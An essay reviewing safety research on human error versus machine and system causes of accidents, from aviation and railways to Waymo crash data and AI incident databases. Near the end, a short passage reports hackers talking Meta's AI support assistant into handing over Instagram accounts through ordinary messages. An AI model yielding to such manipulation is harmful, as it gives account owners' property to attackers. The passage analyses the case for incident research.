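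Leveson's control structure also includes regulators, courts and insurers. In her model, causes can form loops. In the ten years before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. Managers were under pressure to launch more often and reduced safety work. Accidents did not follow immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless, and successful launches raised expectations further. Leveson counts that whole process as a cause, along with the piece of foam that struck the shuttle. Her model includes more causes than Reason's or Perrow's but does not rank them, so a team using it could list forty missing or weak controls and still have to decide which to fix first.

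### Is error a cause or a symptom?

Researchers who favour these wider explanations often contrast an old view of human error with a new one, similar to Reason's contrast between the person approach and the system approach. In the old view, as Dekker describes it, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them, so the remedies include automation as well as discipline and training. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. People have to balance safety against schedules and costs, and organisations make progress by changing people's tools and working conditions. The Institute for Policy Innovation's argument for replacing fallible people with AI belongs to the old view.

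Dekker traces the new view to the American psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who studied "pilot errors" in 1947. They found, for instance, that pilots confused the handles for the flaps and the landing gear, which looked and felt alike and were next to each other. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues made the principle explicit in *Behind Human Error* (1994), where they called erroneous actions "a symptom, not a cause" and wrote that an investigation should start with them and not end there. They also argued that attributing an error to someone is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one.

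The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 near Miami in 1996 shows why many people find this convincing. Oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold and 110 people died. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had loaded the generators without safety caps over the firing pins, and prosecutors charged them. An editor of *Aviation Week & Space Technology* approved of the charges, writing that people need some fear of prosecution. Dekker, relying on an account by the journalist William Langewiesche, writes that the mechanics had to put caps on generators that had "expired" but had not been "expended", that many of the mechanics spoke Spanish as their first language, and that there were no shipping caps in Miami.

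Fear seems unlikely to have produced the caps. Still, fitting them would probably have prevented the fire, so leaving them off was a cause as well as a symptom. Dekker goes further and says that people construct causes rather than find them. He is right that investigators choose which causes to emphasize, but evidence can show whether the generators had caps and whether a generator without one can start a fire.

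The safety consultant Dominic Cooper, writing for the British trade magazine *SHP*, objects that many practitioners now assume the system is always at fault, which he thinks removes accountability. He thinks only the facts of an incident can show whether an error matters more as a consequence or as a cause. In reply to a reader, he mentioned someone who tried to clear a blockage by climbing a ten-foot fence with warning signs and interlocked gates. Investigators could usefully ask how often the machine jammed and who was waiting for it to restart, but the company had already done a good deal to keep people out, and the worker knew what the fence was for.

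Part of this disagreement comes from confusing cause with blame. An action can be a cause of an accident even though the person deserves no blame, as with a slip that anyone might make. Whether punishment makes the next accident less likely is a further question. Dekker believes punishing and learning are mutually exclusive, because frightened employees hide bad news. That is a serious risk, but "mutually exclusive" is too strong. Cooper points to Reason's idea of a just culture, in which investigators rule out causes in the system before holding anyone to account. An airline could promise not to punish pilots who report honest mistakes and still dismiss one who flies drunk.

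Dekker also objects to blaming managers instead of operators. He criticises Shappell and Wiegmann's classification system, which has categories such as a supervisor's failure to provide guidance, oversight or training. He thinks this only moves the judgement up the hierarchy, because the investigator has found another person who should have done better and still has not asked why that person's decision made sense at the time. Woods and colleagues make a similar point in a parable. After an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up, some enlightened people blame the managers and designers. The managers and designers reply that they had deadlines and budgets and could not have known what would happen. They then ask how anyone can tell whether the proposed fixes will be worth the money, and the enlightened people have no ready answer.

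The same criticism applies to the claim that institutions lag behind technology. "The regulator failed to act" is a judgement that does not explain why the regulator failed. If it lacked engineers, the remedy is to hire some. If it had engineers but no legal power to demand information, hiring more would achieve little. Looking for an earlier cause is worthwhile when it leads to a different remedy, and there is less reason to continue when it does not.

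Researchers who agree that blaming operators is a mistake still disagree about what to study. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I. It defines safety as the absence of accidents and looks for weak parts to fix. In *Safer Systems* (2021), he recommends Safety-II, which defines safety as the presence of acceptable results and studies how ordinary work succeeds. He argues that people's successes and failures both come from adjusting what they do to conditions that nobody could fully specify in advance. According to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, supporters of Safety-II have presented it as an addition to Safety-I, not a replacement.

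Leveson rejects Safety-II as "a giant step backward". She says that in 40 years she has never seen engineers work in the way Hollnagel calls Safety-I. She also sees little use in studying success after an accident, because engineers already know why brakes normally stop a car and need to know why the driver did not press them this time. She objects mainly that Safety-II depends too heavily on the skill of operators, who can adapt only if the design allows it. She describes cases in which an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, leaving the pilots too little time to work out what was wrong.

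That is a strong argument against relying on people to rescue a badly designed system. Leveson is less convincing about the value of studying ordinary work, which provides the comparison that NHTSA's sample of crashes lacked. If operators ignored an alarm before most accidents, for instance, studying ordinary days might show that it goes off too often for anyone to respond every time.

### When people blame the machine

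The biases described so far mostly work against people. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports one that works against machines. The researchers randomly assigned 198 participants to four groups. Each participant read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash, then rated how much the driver was to blame and how far the driver had caused it. Depending on the group, the driver was a person or an automated system, and the traffic situation was simple or complex. Although the events were identical, participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers and rated them as more of a cause.

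A second experiment, with 317 participants, added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Participants again blamed machines more overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive. They had thought the machines more likely to make a mistake, so the extra blame does not seem to come from machines falling short of high expectations. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their data could neither confirm nor rule this out. The differences were fairly small, and the participants, recruited online, did not represent the general public.

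Other researchers have found a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed automated cars more in five of six scenarios, but the result was sharply reversed in the other. Who gets more blame also seems to depend on whether a person is there to share it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes an experiment in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake. Participants were more likely to blame the human, whether that person was the main driver or the backup.

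Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people hold even the users of fully driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect the users to foresee what might happen, not because they think the users have more control. If investigators share these tendencies, they will overstate the machine's role when it was driving alone and the person's role when the two were driving together.

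## Does better engineering reduce the harm blamed on people?

Researchers can test whether a new machine prevents more accidents by changing the equipment, leaving the people much as they were, and counting how many still get hurt. They don't have to settle who was to blame for past accidents. Engineers have made such changes several times with good results. In other cases, they removed one human error but left people with a harder job, or the new machine failed in ways the old one could not.

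### Cockpit levers

During the Second World War, American B-17 bombers crashed unusually often on landing, although they had no mechanical faults and their pilots were very well trained. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes how the military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found the reason. Pilots who meant to raise the flaps sometimes raised the wheels, because the two levers were side by side and looked alike. Fitts and Jones later studied these levers. C-47 pilots, whose two controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this error. Since both groups flew for the same air force, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

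Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. Walsh writes that this virtually eliminated confusion between the two levers, though she gives no crash counts from before and after.

Fitts and Jones followed this up in 1947 with 460 accounts of errors in using cockpit controls. In half of them the pilot operated the wrong control, and in one in eight the pilot confused the flaps and wheels, according to a newspaper story about the Air Force's research. The newspaper still ran the story under the headline *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. A companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments, 36 of which were misreadings of the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots at every level of experience made such errors. Fitts and Jones thought better design could eliminate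 most of them, but only after much more research. Their evidence came from pilots' own accounts, so it can show which errors were common but not how many crashes a redesign would prevent.

Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, also gave a formula for deciding where improvement would pay. If the errors of a machine and its operator are unrelated, they combine like this:

total error = √(machine error² + operator error²)

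With a machine error of 10 and an operator error of 50, the total error is about 51. A perfect machine would reduce it only to 50, while halving the operator's error would reduce it to about 27. Fitts's way of reducing the operator's error was to redesign the displays and controls, so the example is not an argument for working on people first. He complained that psychologists had usually accepted whatever the engineers built and only helped people adapt to it.

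### Automatic couplers on American railways

In the 1880s, most American railway workers joined cars with a link and pin. A man stood between the cars as they came together, guided the link into place and dropped the pin. If he was injured, the railway could argue in court that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job. In 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which required couplers that locked on contact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also barred railways from using that argument against workers injured by equipment that broke the new law.

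*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration, gives the yearly casualties among trainmen coupling and uncoupling cars. The rates here are those casualties divided by the number of trainmen employed.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
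| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. The law can't have caused all of this decline. Much of it came in 1894, when the railways were still years from full compliance and an economic depression had reduced traffic. The best evidence that the couplers helped is the drop in injuries between 1899 and 1901, because regulators had extended the final deadline to August 1900. Deaths fell much less over those two years and rose again later. McDonald warns that reporting practices changed, and the trade journal that compiled the figures suspected that better reporting had hidden some of the improvement.

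McDonald's table leaves out railway employees other than trainmen. For the year to June 1903, *Railway Accidents*, a summary of the official returns, gives the same 211 deaths among trainmen as the table, but 281 among all employees. Coupling was therefore still dangerous, though much less so than before for each person doing it.

Engineers had patented workable automatic couplers about twenty years before the law, but it took a legislature and a regulator to get them onto the cars. Railways opposed safety legislation mainly because of its cost, and a coupler was of limited use until other companies' cars had a compatible one.

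### Entering numbers into infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug at whatever rate a nurse enters. In 2006, at a cancer clinic in Edmonton, Canada, a nurse set a chemotherapy pump to 28.8 millilitres an hour instead of 1.2 because she had worked out the daily amount and forgotten to divide by 24. A second nurse checked the calculation and missed the error. The patient received four days' medication in four hours and later died. More care might have prevented the overdose, and so might a pump designed to reject such a high rate.

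Harold Thimbleby and Paul Cairns, in *Reducing number entry errors* (2010), studied a simpler problem. People often enter a value ten times too large or too small by mistyping a zero or a decimal point. Many devices accept an entry with two decimal points and turn it into some number without warning. Thimbleby and Cairns calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, a device that detected and blocked such entries would halve the chance of a tenfold error. Blocking them would not have helped in Edmonton, because 28.8 is a valid number.

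Manufacturers responded to that kind of error with the "smart" pump, which compares each entry with a library of normal doses. In a study published in 2005, Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues tested one on 744 admissions for heart surgery, switching the warnings on in some periods and off in others. The rate of serious medication errors was 2.41 per 100 days of pump use with the warnings and 2.03 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nurses bypassed the drug library about a quarter of the time.

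Dose limits may still be useful despite that result. The pump made it easy to skip the library, and the researchers thought that better use of it might have shown a benefit. The library added steps for busy nurses, who usually lost nothing by skipping them, whereas an automatic coupler made a brakeman's work easier and safer, so he had little reason to bypass it.

### What automation leaves for people to do

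In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why removing most of a person's work can make the rest harder. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who has only been watching needs time to work out what state the process is in. Yet operators are most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened and there is little time.

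Suppose an automatic system needs an operator to step in once in 10,000 hours, and its designers assume that the operator will succeed 99 percent of the time. They should expect one accident in a million hours. If the operator is out of practice and succeeds only 80 percent of the time, there will be one in 50,000 hours, twenty times as many as they planned for. The system might still be safer than manual control. Bainbridge argues that designers can't measure how well an experienced operator performs and then assume the same from someone who hardly ever operates the machine.

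She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She recommended regular manual practice or simulator training. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training.

In aviation, automation has added new kinds of human error without eliminating the old ones. Anthony Ciavarelli, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2001, noted that pilots still selected wrong switches and misread instruments, and that crews of highly automated aircraft could now also confuse one automatic mode with another. Similarly, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study, points out that in cars that steer themselves but need a driver ready to take over, monotony wears down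 drivers' attention and many drivers trust the technology too much.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent dangerous combinations of beam strength and target position. The manufacturer left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

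At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, a radiation therapy operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons. She corrected the letter within a few seconds, and the screen showed the change. But because the machine was still setting its magnets when she made the correction, part of the software kept the old setting. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to frequent, harmless error messages, pressed a key to proceed.

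The operator typed a wrong letter but corrected it, and there would have been no overdose if she had typed more slowly. An investigator who stopped at the last human act could still record two errors, the wrong letter and her decision to carry on. The earlier Therac-20 had a related software fault, but it injured no one because hardware interlocks shut off the beam. The manufacturer left software errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, and later added independent hardware protection to the machine.

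Technical work both caused the Therac-25 accidents and provided the remedy. The case is good evidence for engineered safeguards, but it does little to show that newer technology is safer than what it replaces.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the role that Bainbridge had described. She was alone in a car that normally drove itself, and her job was to watch the road and intervene. She was looking down for most of the six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

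The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

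Its findings about the company are more detailed than that order suggests:

- The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded its record of her movement each time.
- The software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid false alarms.
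- Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its supervisors rarely checked the recordings of drivers at work.

Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake, which was part of a system from Volvo, the car's manufacturer. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

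In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her main examples were Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

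The idea fits the criminal case better than it fits the investigation, in which the board criticised Uber at length. Vasquez had some control, since she had a brake pedal and had agreed to watch the road. But Uber decided how many people would be in the car, what they would have to do and which brakes would work, and punishing Vasquez did not change those decisions. After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member, began monitoring its drivers in real time and left Volvo's braking system on.

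### Self-driving cars with no driver

A driverless car removes the problem of the inattentive supervisor and is the most direct test yet of what happens when engineers replace a fallible person. In 2020, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the federal survey behind the 94 percent figure. They estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of these crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk or tired. To prevent most of the rest, developers would also have to make the cars obey speed limits and drive cautiously, even when passengers wanted to arrive sooner.

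Researchers can now count crashes instead. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. Their main results, reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, included 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) extended its comparison to more than 270 million miles.

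*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study for IIHS, compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless-car companies must report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

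| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Crashes compared with human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human drivers in Waymo's cities | 85% fewer with suspected serious injury |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 222 billion miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable; 81% fewer with injury |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighted by where Waymo drives | 95% fewer with serious injury; 82% fewer with any injury |

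The two smaller comparisons cover mostly the same miles, and Waymo's latest total includes both, so the three results don't independently confirm each other. The IIHS study still matters because people outside Waymo decided which crashes to count. If anything, their method favored human drivers, because it included every Waymo crash that should have been reported, while human drivers leave about half of theirs unreported.

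The benefit varies by place and measure. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's 95 percent figure compares its rate of serious crashes, including those that other drivers caused, with the rate for human drivers. It is based on about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Its similarity to the old 94 percent figure is a coincidence and doesn't support that figure.

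The human comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars, so it is the right group for asking whether replacing the average driver would reduce harm. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and Waymo says that researchers lack the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo's human figures leave out freeways, and neither the human data nor the Waymo data includes much driving in snow. Waymo's cars also use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted. Some crashes involve an empty robotaxi, which would lower the injury rate a little however well the car drove, because there is nobody inside to injure. That can't explain why injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 percent lower.

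Deaths are too rare to compare with any confidence. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over the total distance Waymo has driven would have produced only three or four deaths.

The detailed figures suggest that Waymo's cars avoid their own mistakes and also many collisions that other drivers would have started. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had 404. In a typical collision between two cars, one driver makes the main error. A car that never made such an error, but otherwise drove like an average person, would still be in roughly half of those crashes, far more than 15. Waymo's cars did less well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 that caused injury against an expected 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91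 percent less often than human drivers, but that other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often.

These results don't show that automated cars in general are safe. The IIHS researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival company, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision. A human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car.

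Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, but some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped and then drove on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, one while a student was crossing the road. This fault would not show up in any of the crash rates unless a car hit someone.

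People who pass stopped school buses each have their own reasons, but a fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct a fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. One update could in principle fix them all, which no training course could do for 3,000 drivers. However, most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had finished installing the update. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had failed.

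## What do records of AI incidents show about people and machines as causes?

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. Few makers of chatbots, image generators or hiring software publish anything comparable, so research on what causes harm from these systems relies mostly on collections of news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged AI-related harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment.

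Anyone can submit a report to the database through a public web form, and editors review it before adding it, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Nearly all the reports are news or trade articles in English. The founders modelled the database on aviation's accident databases, but aviation has specialist investigators, while the editors here usually have only what journalists could find out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that the database held 1,505 incidents by late 2026.

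### How the database codes causes

A language model has sorted many of these incidents using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It assigns three codes for causes:

- Entity is whatever the reports present as the main cause. The code is "AI" if the harm came from the system's own decisions or actions, and "human" if it came from something people did, such as choosing poor training data or using the system improperly.
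- Intent is whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal.
- Timing is whether the problem arose before or after people started using the system.

The database displays these totals for 988 incidents:

| Code | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699 (71%), human 281 (28%), other 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional 560 (57%), intentional 416 (42%), other 12 (1%) |
| Timing | After deployment 958 (97%), before 22 (2%), other 8 (1%) |

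The "human" code in this taxonomy doesn't measure human error, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that people cause most of the harm. The code includes deliberate fraud, and it misses many engineers' mistakes because a badly designed system that goes wrong can count as "AI". Incidents coded "AI" can also involve intentional harm. Only 289 incidents are coded "human" or "other", so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must be coded "AI". Many of those probably involve fake videos or voices that someone generated to deceive people.

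The 988 incidents are also an older subset of MIT's tracker, which covered 1,366 by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). MIT's summary of the full dataset classifies about half of the incidents as intentional, but it doesn't include updated totals for people and machines. The share attributed to people rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so the 71 percent attributed to AI is probably too high for recent incidents.

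### The rise of deliberate harm

MIT also reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year over the same five years, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

These trends are consistent with each other. Since 2022, image and voice generators have become cheap and easy to use, and a fraudster needs one that works well. Richards and colleagues describe a case in which the generator worked as its users intended. Scammers allegedly used generated pictures to convince a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt, and she sent them $850,000.

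The share of incidents that are capability failures can fall while their number rises. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, 100 incidents would become 225 after two years. If capability failures rose from 40 to 60 over the same period, their share would fall from 40 to 27 percent.

### Intended use and misuse

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) try to separate misuse from other causes more carefully. To study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause, they combined the AI Incident Database with two other collections, one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. For 1,901 of these, a company that provided or used the AI system had filed reports with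 the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident.

A language model read the records and linked articles for each incident and had to support every label with a quotation. One label showed whether the harm came from the use that the provider intended. This depended on how someone used the system, not whether it worked. A self-driving car that hits someone on an ordinary trip causes harm during its intended use, but using an image generator for blackmail is misuse even if the generator works perfectly. For misuse, the model also recorded whether the organisation running the system, a user, or a third party such as a hacker was responsible.

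To check the labels, the researchers had a person code 100 incidents and a second language model code a tenth of the whole set. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa across all labels was 0.92 between the main model and the person. Between the two models, it was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system.

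The main results are broken down by type of risk, which gives a rough measure of misuse. The proportions vary enormously with the sample:

| Sample | Incidents | Malicious actors and misuse | System failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, older count | 988 | 29% | 26% |
| Three databases combined | 9,001 | 43% | 13% |
| Incidents matched to company filings | 1,901 | 8% | 30% |

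Someone could use the second row to argue that misuse is over three times as common as system failure, and the third to argue nearly the reverse. The matched sample contains little misuse mainly because the researchers could include only incidents they could match to an organisation's filings. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the sources named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system, so there were no filings to match. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

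Allmendinger and colleagues also recorded where the harm first arose. With seven incidents excluded, it arose in the system's own output or behaviour in 58 percent of the matched cases, in people's interaction with the system in 25 percent, and in wider systems such as labour markets or the news media in 17 percent. The last category is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural harm. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. It would be hard to identify a person who made a mistake or a machine that malfunctioned in that case.

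### Design choices behind machine failures

Many failures attributed to AI start with a developer's decision. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, using twelve pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. They then examined 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database.

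For each incident, a language model judged whether the AI system had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. By this test, a mismatch with workers' preferences contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 percent. The researchers blamed developers when the surveyed developers had preferred the unwanted trait. They report that this was true of 73.6 percent of the mismatched tasks, but their counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5 percent.

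One of their cases is the system Amazon used to manage its Flex delivery drivers, which dismissed drivers largely on measures such as punctuality and penalised some for traffic or bad weather. Human resources staff had told the researchers they wanted explainable systems for this kind of work, while developers gave more weight to speed. The design explanation is convincing here because somebody had to decide that the system could dismiss people with little human review.

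The overall figures are less convincing. The most common mismatch, in 59 percent of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Almost any wrong answer could be called imprecise, and a precise system would by definition have avoided it. The test also identifies one cause without ruling out others. In another case, a legal AI tool invented court decisions that ended up in an urgent filing in South Africa. Either a more practical tool or a lawyer who looked up the cases would have prevented this. The survey also recorded developers' general preferences rather than their decisions about the systems that failed.

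### Who takes responsibility afterwards

Richards and colleagues studied what happened after 962 incidents. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 of these incidents as responses, meaning official acknowledgements from whoever developed or deployed the system. About 97 percent of the tagged reports did not meet that definition. Some were reactions from victims or legislators, and others were statements journalists had obtained from companies.

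Those statements often blamed someone else. A model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it to their practice. Sports Illustrated's publisher, accused of running AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, blamed the company that had supplied the articles. This affects the counts too, because journalists quote such statements in the articles that the classifiers work from. The accident reports behind Heinrich's figures had a similar weakness.

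Knowing who was responsible did not reliably lead to accountability. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9 percent of all incidents, most often because someone had shared a deepfake anonymously, yet these incidents made up 29 percent of those with tagged responses. For example, after fake nude pictures of pupils reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and people called for new laws.

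### One incident, coded two ways

In April 2026, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. The assistant could reset passwords, and the hackers persuaded it with ordinary text messages to link existing accounts to their own email addresses. They reached the former Obama White House account, among others. Under MIT's definitions, a coder could reasonably choose either value for each of the three codes:

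| Code | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: the assistant gave the accounts away | Human: the hackers tricked it, and Meta's staff had let it reset passwords without a reliable identity check |
| Intent | Intentional: the hackers wanted the accounts | Unintentional: Meta wanted to help people who were locked out |
| Timing | After deployment: the takeovers happened then | Before deployment: the weakness was there when Meta launched the assistant |

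The databases differ over this case. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the assistant, but Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta. They also classify the incident as a security vulnerability in an AI system, which they group under "system failures", although it was a deliberate attack.

Each reading in the table identifies something that was necessary for the takeovers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) handles such cases better by recording several factors for each incident. It treats an AI agent's own error as the factor closest to the harm, but traces that error to the system's design and the circumstances of its use. Most of the large counts allow only one cause per incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for example, classifies each of 1,331 incidents involving children by the failure that contributed most directly. The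 American road survey similarly assigned each crash a single "critical reason".

The high kappa values don't show that the coding rule suits the question, because two coders who follow the same rule for choosing one cause will usually agree even if it doesn't.

### How uncertain the labels are

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well eight language models classify incidents. Two experts independently coded ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce joint answers. On entity, intent and timing, every model agreed with the joint answers more often than the experts had agreed with each other before that.

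Ten incidents is a very small sample. If a model matched the experts on nine of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Some other labels were much less reliable. Four of the eight models did worse than chance when they sorted incidents by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the experts' level of agreement, but they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions.

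Random labelling mistakes would probably not reverse AI's 71 percent majority. If the classifier had mislabelled one incident in ten, equally in both directions, the true share would be about 76 percent. The choice of definition matters more, because a coder who treated every design flaw as a human decision could move a large share of the "AI" incidents to the "human" category. The MIT researchers suggest that future models could score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one, which would at least show joint causes.

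### What the counts leave out

Even perfect labels would not show how often AI systems or their users cause harm, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how often people use them. If use doubled while incidents rose by 50 percent, the number of incidents per use would fall by a quarter. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies often keep reliability data private. The OECD (2025) finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of news depends on journalists' interests as well as on how much people use AI.

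Journalists and editors also decide which incidents enter the record. Companies rarely disclose incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' securities filings reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. News coverage favours surprising and controversial events, so a hiring system that rejects good applicants without anyone noticing may never enter the record.

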